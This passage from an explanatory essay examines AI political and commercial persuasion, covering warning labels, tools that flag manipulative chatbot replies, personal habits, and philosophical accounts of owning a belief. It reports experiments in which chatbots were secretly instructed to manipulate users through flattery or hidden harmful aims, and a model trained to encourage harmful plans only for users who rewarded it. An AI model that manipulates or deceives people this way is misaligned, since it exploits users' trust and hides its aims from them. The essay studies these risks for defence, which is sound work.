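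It is unclear which part of the disclosure made the difference. Everyone had heard that the chatbot came from a campaign for the policy, so they could have guessed its side. The most alarming new information may have been that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so its disclosure might reduce persuasion less.

A warning may help even if it doesn't mention a particular chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some people a short general notice before a conversation. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

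Across two studies, warnings reduced belief change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. In one study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The pooled reduction was modest in absolute terms, at about 2 points out of 100. The paper reporting these studies has not yet been peer reviewed.

The study with Grok also tested a warning that named the side the chatbot would take. This warning reduced belief change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general version. Naming the side therefore had no detectable added benefit, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

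None of these experiments with warnings had a group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so the shifts from before to after don't isolate the effect of persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against whichever side a person started on. Extreme first ratings would drift back towards the middle anyway, through regression to the mean, and that drift would be counted as persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the drift should affect both groups equally.

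Because of the drift, the 48% could be an underestimate. Suppose unwarned people move 8 points and warned people move 4, which looks like a reduction of half. If 2 points in each group are drift, the warning cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds.

If general warnings work this well, they have a practical advantage over intent disclosure, because a school or a browser could provide them without the operator's help. Intent disclosure depends on operators telling the truth about their instructions. They have a reason not to, because people who saw the campaign's instructions found its methods less acceptable and wanted tougher penalties for it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* therefore argues that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. It suggests borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which make advertisers name their sponsors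 but don't cover chatbots.

### Why warnings fail in some settings

Warnings made no difference to people who wrote with a biased autocomplete, and labels on sponsored books did little to help shoppers resist a persuasive chatbot. Warnings worked better in political conversations.

One possible explanation is that users can see that a political chatbot is an opponent. It makes a case, and they can argue back, whereas autocomplete seems like part of the keyboard. But the shopping chatbot was just as visible, so this explains the shopping result only if shoppers saw that chatbot as a helper even after reading the labels.

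Knowing the direction of the influence explains less about whether people resist it than one might expect. The shopping labels showed which books the chatbot was promoting but did little, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without naming a side. Perhaps people didn't need to be told the side, because a chatbot that argues for a policy reveals it in its first reply, though a suggested half-sentence reveals less.

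It may also matter who writes the words. People who accept a suggestion put the assistant's claim into their own essay and may then feel committed to it. This could explain the failure with autocomplete but not the one in the shop, since the shoppers didn't write the sales pitch.

The effort it takes to resist is the explanation that best fits all the results. In the political conversations, people had rated the policy minutes earlier and could resist by giving the same answer again. Shoppers had no earlier choice to go back to and would have had to compare books they hadn't read. Writers were busy composing and had last given their opinion weeks before, if at all. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a research summary, reports that Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people's mental capacity affects whether they infer a persuader's motives. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et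 al., 2026) cites five studies in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on an AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task themselves.

This is an explanation after the fact, and the studies differed in many other ways. An experiment could distinguish between the possible explanations by keeping the topic and the warning the same. Everyone would use an assistant secretly instructed to favour a rent cap, and a random half would see the warning. The researchers would also vary the following conditions independently.

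| What the researchers vary | Explanation it tests | The warning should help more when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant argues openly or presents itself as a neutral guide | A visible opponent | It argues openly |
| The warning names the assistant's side or doesn't | A known direction | It names the side |
| People write a paragraph in their own words or build it from the assistant's sentences | Who composes the words | They use their own words |
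| A list of checked counterarguments is one click away or isn't available | The effort of checking | The list is available |
| People first rate the cap minutes or weeks before | An easy answer to return to | They rated it minutes before |

Based on how much ratings varied in the campaign experiment, the new experiment would need roughly 5,000 people to distinguish reliably between a warning that reduces persuasion by 6 points and one that reduces it by 3.

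### Tools that flag manipulative replies

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a tool that tries to point out which replies to distrust during a conversation, which a warning beforehand can't do. When a second model detects a manipulative tactic, an animated dog beside the chat barks and invites the user to think again.

The researchers tested it on 150 people, in five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with GPT-4o, which had instructions to use a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 replies. For example, it praised the user's judgement before making a suggestion, or described one hotel much more warmly than another. The researchers then counted how often people followed its advice in those 10 replies.

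| Help that people received | How often they followed the manipulative advice |
| --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. With them, 13% of people chose a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated, compared with 50% of those who had no help. The researchers expected written answers to make the warnings more effective, but found no sign of this. However, the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly, and with 30 people in each group, their order in the table could easily be due to chance.

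People could also click on a message to flag it as manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. The dismissable warnings changed what people chose but didn't increase flagging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. Alternatively, people may have seen no reason to flag a message when a warning had already appeared.

The dog also made many mistakes. For the average person who could dismiss its warnings, it barked at 8.7 of the 10 manipulative replies and at 4.1 of the other 18, so about a third of its warnings were false alarms. (Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the other replies they checked, so few of these warnings were lucky catches.)

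Ordinary conversations probably contain far less manipulation, so a much larger share of the warnings would be false. Suppose 1 reply in 50 is manipulative and the warning system is as accurate as before. In 1,000 replies, it would catch about 17 of the 20 manipulative ones and wrongly flag about 222 of the 980 harmless ones, so about 93% of its warnings would be false. Users might learn to ignore the warnings, or believe them and reject good advice.

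*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a paper from October 2026, tested an interface called DISARM in an experiment with 488 people in the United States. They asked for everyday advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. The chatbot planned its tactic before each reply, and DISARM avoided false alarms by reading that plan, which a real tool wouldn't have.

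After the third reply, DISARM showed users a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then put a tag under each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag showed the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while people with it moved 3.3. The study's software had steered everyone towards topics on which their first rating was low, so ratings would probably have risen a little anyway, and much of the 3.3-point rise may not be due to persuasion.

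This reduction is larger than any from the general warnings or intent disclosures, but the experiment doesn't show that the tags caused it, because the initial notice might have been enough alone. The researchers also tried to build a version that worked from the text of the conversation. Two people who labelled the tactics in 100 replies agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. A tool for real conversations would have to make those judgements without seeing the plan.

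Even a tool that reliably warned users about manipulation would have drawbacks. It would have to read the whole conversation, which may be private, and its owner could use the warnings to steer people too. Users may also feel protected by the tool and keep talking to a chatbot they should leave.

### Habits a person can adopt alone

Most people have no such tool, and there is little direct evidence about what they can do without one.

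**Writing down one's view first** makes a later change easier to notice, because people's memory of an old opinion can drift towards the new one. It doesn't prevent persuasion, since nearly all the participants in these experiments rated the claim just before the conversation and many still changed their minds. There is also some evidence that committing to an answer before seeing an AI's recommendation makes people less likely to accept a bad one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of single decisions in which this kind of measure worked, and another, on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which similar measures failed. It would help the tenant to write down her reasons as well as her opinion, so that she can later see which ones came from the assistant.

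**Asking for the opposite case** has better support. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, hearing the other side undid the persuasion, but the researchers arranged for people to hear it, whereas a user has to think of asking. In the DISARM experiment, users asked for another perspective in 5.5% of their messages. People who more often made such requests, or set limits on what the chatbot did, were influenced slightly less, but the link disappeared under a second statistical test. The link may also reflect that people who are hard to persuade ask more questions. If the tenant suspects that an operator favours one side, she would do better to ask a different assistant, because the first could give her only the weak objections.

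**Checking sources** can expose false claims but not facts the AI left out. In the DISARM experiment, only 21 of 1,927 messages asked for evidence or tried to verify a claim, too few to show how well checking works. The most practical approach is to check, outside the chat, the one or two claims that would change the decision if they were false.

**Consulting a second model** is a less independent check than it seems. If the tenant tells both assistants that she supports the cap, both may agree with her for that reason. The second answer will be more independent if she asks without revealing her opinion or the first assistant's answer. A second model may be more useful for finding counterarguments than for judging whether the first has manipulated her, since the models tested so far have done poorly at that. None of the experiments here tested the practice of consulting a second model.

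**Waiting** can help because a chatbot's persuasive effect fades, but only over weeks and months, so sleeping on a decision for one night may not do much. The view the chatbot encouraged may also last longer if the person argues for it or writes it down while waiting. Waiting probably helps most when people use the time to look for opposing arguments, especially before they sign a contract or send a letter they can't take back.

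### The cost of distrust

Every measure that makes people harder to persuade can also stop them from learning. *Discernment* means accepting good information and rejecting bad, while general distrust means rejecting more of both.

Suppose an accurate assistant and a misleading one would each move the tenant 12 points. She ought to move the full 12 points for the accurate one and not at all for the misleading one. A warning that halves the effect of both leaves her 6 points off in every conversation. Without the warning, she is 12 points off after a misleading conversation and correct after an accurate one:

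- average error without the warning = 12 × share of conversations that mislead her
- average error with the warning = 6

On these numbers, the warning makes her more accurate only if more than half of her conversations are misleading. It could still be worthwhile if misleading conversations are rarer but do much more damage, as in decisions about loans or medicines.

A warning that improves discernment would not make people learn less from accurate answers. The experiments can't show whether existing warnings improve discernment, because the chatbot was trying to steer people in all of them. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning lowered trust in generative AI by 0.83 points out of 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is encouraging, but people can say they trust AI as much as before and still learn less from the next accurate answer. In the DISARM experiment,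 trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups once people learned of the chatbot's hidden aim. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the disclosures.

People may have been persuaded less partly because they learned less, since the campaign chatbot argued with facts and evidence. Nobody knows whether halving the effect is too much or too little. Wood and Quinn's work is a reason for concern, because people who respond to a warning by defending their existing views will also resist a true message.

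Other research suggests that training can improve discernment. *Inoculation* teaches people about manipulative tactics before they meet them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from material such as social media posts, which don't adapt to the reader as a chatbot does.

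Researchers could test whether a warning improves discernment by giving it to people who talk with an accurate, balanced assistant and to people who talk with a misleading one. If it does, it should reduce the misleading assistant's effect while leaving the accurate one's mostly intact.

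## Whether anyone can judge AI influence from outside it

Suppose the tenant writes down her view before the chat, asks a different assistant for the objections and looks up the figures on the council's website. She still has to decide which objections are strong and which sources to believe. If a year of daily conversations with an assistant has changed how she makes those decisions, her checks may have the same fault as the beliefs she is checking.

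### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could turn this worry into an argument about every regular user:

1. To check whether an assistant has misled her, a user must rely on her own judgement.
2. Long use of the assistant shapes that judgement.
3. So a long-term user cannot check the assistant's influence from a standpoint it has not shaped.
4. A check from a standpoint that the assistant has shaped is worthless.
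5. So a long-term user cannot tell whether the assistant has misled her.

Steps 1 and 2 do establish step 3, but that is a modest result. To reach the alarming conclusion, the sceptic must also assume that checks shaped by AI are worthless, which is easy to do without noticing. A pupil who learned arithmetic from a teacher can still use it to catch the teacher's mistakes.

### Relying on one's own judgement

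The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), accepts something like the first premise and applies it to all thinking. Someone who doubts her memory can consult her diary, but she has to trust her eyes to read it and her memory to recognise the handwriting. Nobody can show that all their faculties are reliable without using some of them. Zagzebski concludes that self-trust is unavoidable and reasonable, and that the best test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection.

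The first premise is therefore true, but it is equally true of people who have never used a chatbot. It raises a problem specific to AI only if assistants damage the judgement people use when they reflect.

### Does using an assistant weaken the ability to check?

The persuasion experiments show that an assistant can give people new beliefs. The sceptic must also show that it makes people less inclined or less able to check those beliefs.

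In psychology, *cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to a tool, such as a calculator. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for other evidence. Shaw and Nave argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) that AI assistants also encourage *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt the machine's answer as their own without evaluating it.

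In one experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

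People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Their overall confidence was also higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

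The 79.8% figure overstates the surrender, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to give unaided, and some would have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant. If the assistant affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is still large.

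In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, so many people who hadn't checked the assistant's answers were evidently able to do so.

Accepting an assistant's answer can also be sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule this out by asking about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which their model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they did so 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could ask for its advice. In another, access to AI raised their confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut their correct answers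 from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained or lost 10 cents per answer and saw a reminder before each question, they declined to answer 41% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with it.

The design ensured that trusting the model would turn out badly, but people still had reasons to trust it, since nobody had told them it was bad at this. The experiments show more clearly that a ready answer removes the feeling of not knowing that often prompts people to check.

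Whether people lose the ability to check is a separate question. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems for about 10 minutes, some with GPT-5 and some without. Everyone then attempted three more problems without it. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with GPT-5 could have met that threshold by copying its answers.

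A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before GPT-5 was available, and the gap shrank to 71% with GPT-5 against 77% without. People who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without it. Participants chose how to use it, so these two groups may have differed in other ways. The most likely explanation for the overall gap is that people without GPT-5 got more practice, not that people with it lost a skill they already had.

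The evidence on established skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

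None of this evidence measures whether someone who has used an assistant for years can still recognise a slanted argument. The second premise is probably true to some degree, but the best evidence concerns people's willingness to check an assistant's output within a single session. Paying people and giving them feedback partly restored that willingness.

### Testing beliefs one at a time

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people improving their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing planks while standing on the others because they can never take the whole ship apart in dry dock. The tenant can likewise read the draft law to check the claim that the cap exempts new buildings. She relies on her ability to read English and her trust that the council published the real text, and a year of chatting with the AI about rent is unlikely to have damaged either.

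The sceptic's fourth premise is too strong, because a person can still use her other beliefs and skills to test an influence that has shaped some of her judgement.

Testing beliefs one at a time works less well when many of them came from the same source. If the tenant learned from one assistant what rent caps do, which economists to trust and what counts as a fair rent, she may test each belief against the others and find that they agree. She can still miss a slant in what the assistant mentioned, because each belief may be true.

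### Records, forecasts and other people

She can do better with evidence that the assistant had no part in producing, such as an old note of what she used to think, the outcome of a forecast, or something a friend might know that she doesn't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such evidence matters. Participants talked with a model about five questions on science, logic, probability or general facts, and some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the model persuaded people after a run of accurate or inaccurate advice.

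| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People learned to trust the accurate model more than the inaccurate one only when they had outside feedback. This supports the sceptic's view of users who rely only on their impression of an assistant, but it counts against the claim that influenced people can't correct themselves.

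Feedback also had limits. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers made each student's last question one they had been very unsure about. Even students who had watched the model get four questions wrong accepted its answer to this one 61% of the time, while about 40% would have switched by chance.

These students knew that the model had often been wrong, but not why. They rated "it made errors" and "someone instructed it to argue for a wrong answer" as about equally likely, although the researchers had given it that instruction. The difference matters to the tenant because a careless adviser will make mistakes in both directions, whereas one instructed to oppose the cap will make mistakes that favour landlords.

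Outside feedback is also scarce where people might want it most. As Jones and colleagues point out, it may come late, depend on many other causes or never come at all. The tenant can check her next rent bill to see whether the assistant calculated her savings correctly. The cap's effect on the supply of homes may take years to appear, and economists may still disagree about it, while no future event will settle whether the cap is fair.

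### Education and friendship

Educated people can judge their own education, and people can tell whether a close friend is a bad influence. Some of the sharpest critics of schools learned to argue in school. None of this would be possible if any check shaped by an influence were worthless for judging that influence. So the sceptic must either accept that almost nobody can judge anything or explain why AI is different.

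Nobody has ever had a standpoint free of other people's influence, because everyone depends on what others tell them. David Hume had suggested that people trust such reports because they have found by experience that the reports usually match the facts. In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady replies that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of the reports they rely on. If "experience" includes what other people have found, they know about that only from more reports. Coady concludes that trust in testimony is as basic as trust in perception or memory.

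Zagzebski goes further, arguing that it can be reasonable to let an authority's view *replace* one's own reasons on a question rather than add to them. A patient does this when she lets a pharmacist settle the dose. She still governs her own beliefs, because she has conscientiously judged that she is more likely to be right if she believes the pharmacist than if she works it out herself. The same standard could justify trusting an assistant, but the user would need good grounds for thinking it reliable on that subject, and a fluent answer doesn't provide them.

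### How gullible people are

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans evolved ways to judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a message fits what they already believe. If listeners believed everything they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote that paper, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against their audience's existing beliefs.

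In a 1993 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people to read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, and then to recommend a prison sentence. People distracted by a second task were more likely to treat the false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe what they read first and need effort to disbelieve it. Sperber and colleagues reply that readers in experiments of this kind had little reason to care about the statements, and that the effect disappears when people learn something useful from a statement being false.

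Recent evidence on AI supports parts of both views. The eight-week field experiment, in which hidden persuasion barely changed people's opinions, fits Mercier's view. So does a finding from Jones and colleagues that models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for falsehoods only if people had been very confident in their first answer. This is what we would expect if people check messages against what they already know, but it also suggests that they have little protection on subjects they know little about.

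People's ways of judging a speaker may also work badly on assistants. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people trusted a model's advice 83% of the time and a human's 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Warmth is much weaker evidence of goodwill in a system whose training rewarded replies that people liked than in a friend, who would lose the friendship if she were caught lying.

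### What may be different about AI

The comparison with education and friendship refutes the sceptic's general argument. A narrower version could still be right if assistants interfere with the checks that people use on teachers and friends.

One possible difference is that an assistant adapts to each user. Good teachers do this too, and in the large persuasion experiments personal information made models only slightly more persuasive. Adaptation matters more when users try to check an assistant by comparing their experiences. Williams and colleagues trained a model that encouraged harmful plans only when talking to the few simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. If one of those users had asked her friends about the assistant, they would have truthfully said that it gave them sensible advice.

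An assistant's aims are also hard to inspect. People judge a friend's motives from years of behaviour and from what others say about her. An audit of the social network X shows how much work it can take to judge a machine's aims. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) recreated a feature that asks the model Grok to explain a post, and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post's stance and only 4% opposed it.

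The researchers then removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a line about "challenging mainstream narratives". They could do this because X had published its instructions. Someone who clicks the button once sees three plausible sentences and has no way to discover the pattern. (The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and another model classified the claims, so the result may not describe Grok's explanations in general.)

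The third difference is that *one model advises very many people*, so their errors are correlated. Suppose the tenant asks five neighbours whether the cap would reduce the supply of homes, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they reached their views independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, and all five will be wrong about once in 400 times. If all five repeat the same answer from an assistant that has a 70% chance of being right, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. When all five agree, the tenant can't tell from their agreement alone whether they reached their views independently.

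Schools and newspapers produce shared errors too, but anyone can read a national curriculum or yesterday's newspaper. The advice that an assistant gives a million people is spread over a million private conversations.

Using different assistants might not make the neighbours much more independent. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models tended to shift the posts in similar directions, for instance in favour of feminism and against atheism. The researchers suggest this may be because the models' training data largely overlap.

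So the differences weaken some checks but not others. Tailored replies and shared errors make asking other users less useful, but they don't affect a rent bill, a letter written before the tenant had an assistant, or a friend who learned about housing by working in it.

### Whether abstaining works

A user who doubts her own checks could stop using assistants. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who consulted the assistant once or never did about as well as people without access to it, whether its answers were right or wrong. The comparison isn't perfect, because these people chose to use the assistant little or not at all, and they also trusted AI less. Still, answers they never read are unlikely to have misled them.

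People who abstain lose the assistant's help when it is right. On the first experiment's figures, people with access would do better on average than people working alone if the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time (31.5 + 39.5 × 0.36 ≈ 45.8). A reliable assistant could be right far more often. The case for abstaining is stronger when nobody can tell how often the assistant is right, or when the main aim is for the person to work out her own view.

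Staying outside AI influence is also becoming harder. In one version of Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. People declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% when no AI answer appeared. Search engines now often show AI-written summaries by default, so someone who avoids chatbots can still read a model's answer before she has thought of her own.

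Influence can also arrive through other people. Tsirtsis and colleagues, most of whom work at the Oxford Internet Institute, used a mathematical model to study what happens when an AI tool edits posts on a social network. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 100 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = *s* × starting opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the posts she reads

Here *s* is her stubbornness, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the tool moves the opinion in each post partway towards a fixed point of its own.

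Suppose the average opinion of the rent cap in the tenant's city is 40, everyone's stubbornness is 0.3, and people influence each other equally. The tool moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80, so on the first day the average post is 4 points more favourable than its writer's opinion. Readers move towards what they read and write new posts from their new opinions, and the tool edits those as well. The average opinion eventually settles at about 47.6, a rise of 7.6 points, compared with the first day's slant of 4.

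The researchers also ran simulations on the follower connections of about 80,000 Twitter users. They estimated the tool's effect from real edits by the model Gemma 3. The largest long-run change they found was 8.9 times the initial slant, with 60% of people using the tool to write about abortion. In the simple version, a multiple that high would require people to give their starting opinion at most about a tenth of the weight, which seems low for a subject like abortion.

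In this model, refusing to use the tool barely protects the person who refuses. The posts she reads change her opinion by the same rule whether or not she lets the tool edit her own posts. Her refusal mainly protects her followers, who read what she actually wrote.

This follows from how the researchers built the model, so it isn't a finding about real people. They reported the population's average opinions and didn't measure how far any real reader moved. They also scored the edited posts with software, which may respond to a more confident style as well as to a change of opinion. Real readers might discount posts that sound machine-polished. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI editing can also benefit a network by making people less likely to separate by opinion, though it cites evidence that AI influence also affects later conversations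 between people, including the language they use.

A randomly chosen control group is the closest researchers can get to opinions that an assistant hasn't shaped, but if assistants also affect non-users, comparing users with that group can underestimate the effect. If an assistant moves its users' opinions by 6 points, and those users then move their friends in the control group by 2 points in the same direction, researchers will measure an effect of 4 points instead of 6. They could reduce this error by assigning whole towns, instead of individuals, to use the assistant or go without it. They could also compare today's opinions with surveys from before assistants were common, but they would then have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that has changed since.

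## When a belief or a text is still one's own

Everyone's opinions have outside causes, so if the tenant's letter to the council is her own, that can't be because nothing influenced it. Someone who calls a text or a belief "mine" could mean any of four things:

- **"I originated it."** The idea or the wording started with me.
- **"I endorse it."** I have thought about it and accept it.
- **"I can explain and defend it."** I could say why it is true and answer a fair objection.
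- **"I deserve credit or blame for it."** People could fairly praise or criticise me for it.

These usually occur together when someone writes alone, but they can occur separately within a single page written with an assistant. Suppose the tenant's letter also contains an angry line about her landlord, which she typed herself and now regrets, and a false claim that the cap exempts new buildings, which the assistant wrote and she never checked.

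| Part of the letter | Did she originate it? | Does she endorse it? | Can she defend it? | Credit or blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The angry line | Yes | No | No | Blame |
| The $1,620 saving | Only the rent figures | Yes | Yes, she can redo the sum | A little credit |
| The paragraph about schools | No | Yes | Only until someone asks how many children it affects | Little credit |
| The false claim about new buildings | No | Yes | No | Blame for not checking |

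Asking "Did you write this yourself?" is therefore a poor way to tell whether the letter is hers. The answer shows only where the letter came from, and origin matters little for most beliefs. For example, hardly anyone who believes that the earth goes round the sun worked it out alone.

### Accepting a desire as one's own

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that a desire is someone's own because of her attitude towards it. People want things, but they also want to have some desires and to be rid of others. A *second-order volition* is a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt calls a creature without such wishes a "wanton" and not a person, because it acts on its strongest desire and doesn't care which one that is.

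Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. By siding with that desire he makes it "more truly his own", so he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. The willing addict has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it, and would try to revive it if it faded. He couldn't stop if he wanted to, yet Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

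The tenant is like the willing addict in that she would put the paragraph about schools back if someone deleted it. On Frankfurt's theory, it doesn't matter that her desire to make this point began with a machine.

Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, which makes ownership easy to acquire. Most people who compared their own paragraph with an AI's preferred the AI's, and if a momentary preference is enough for ownership, the AI's paragraph became theirs when they chose it.

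The philosopher Gary Watson raised a deeper problem in 1975. He argued that a second-order volition is just another desire, and asked why it should count as the person's own any more than the desires it is about. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by decisively committing to one desire. As Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

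### "I endorse it, so it is mine"

The tenant could defend her letter with an argument in Frankfurt's spirit:

1. A belief is someone's own if it expresses her considered view.
2. Whatever she accepts on reflection expresses her considered view.
3. The tenant has reflected on the argument about schools and accepts it.
4. So the argument is her own, wherever it came from.

The first premise is plausible if "own" means "endorsed", but it doesn't show that she deserves credit for the argument or could defend it. The third premise is a doubtful factual claim, since she kept the paragraph only because it was well written and she had no objection.

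The second premise is the controversial one, because something may have tampered with the reflection itself. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known example. Ann is a philosopher who has come to value her work above almost everything else after years of thought. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things and publishes less. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. When Beth reflects the next day, she approves of her new devotion to work and has no wish to lose it. Any test based only on her present state of mind must treat her like Ann, yet many people think that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not. Cyr's *Carving a Life From Legacy* (2018) makes the same point about a recently brainwashed criminal, whom many of us would call unfree even if he wanted to be moved by the desire to commit the crime.

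A defender of endorsement can reply that all values have causes. Ann didn't choose her parents, her teachers or the book that first interested her in philosophy. If an outside cause were enough to stop a value from being one's own, nobody would have values of their own.

But this reply protects Beth's new values as well as Ann's. Garnett (2015) describes how *incompatibilists*, who think that nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything people do, use this as an objection. They ask why it should matter that another person does the shaping, if someone can be free even though natural forces have shaped her completely. Some philosophers accept that it doesn't matter and say that Beth's values are now her own. Anyone who doubts this needs to show how brainwashing differs from an ordinary upbringing.

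Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes two rival explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree. Incompatibilists say that they lack ultimate control over their actions. Many of their opponents say that manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. The first explanation doesn't distinguish Beth from Ann, since Ann didn't ultimately control what shaped her either. The second works better but needs adjusting, because Beth may reason perfectly well the next day. The problem is that she had no chance to use her reasoning while she was acquiring the values.

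### How she came to hold it

According to Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, theorists of autonomy commonly hold that a desire must have the right sort of history to be autonomous, which usually means proper origins. Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, gives a detailed version. He imagines a woman who was fiercely taught while growing up that wives should be subservient. She moves to a society full of opportunities but stays with an abusive husband because she wants to. Nobody is stopping her from leaving, and her desires are consistent, but Christman says she is unfree because the way she acquired them never let her consider reasonable alternatives.

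He proposes that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four conditions hold:

- She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
- She did not resist that development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
- Her lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she had autonomously chosen to expose herself to it.
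- Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational. At least, they contain no contradictions or mistakes in logic.

The conditions concern how she came to have the desire, not whether she would have wanted it beforehand. Christman's example is love. Few people plan whom to fall in love with, but they may have no objection to how it happened.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman said he hoped the model would also apply to values, character traits and many other mental states, so it is fair to apply it to the tenant's opinion. Suppose someone had stopped her halfway through the evening and explained that three of the assistant's four paragraphs favoured the cap because she had opened with her rent increase. Her support for the cap passes the second condition if she would have read on without objecting, but fails if she would have demanded the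 other side first, even if she is still happy with the opinion today.

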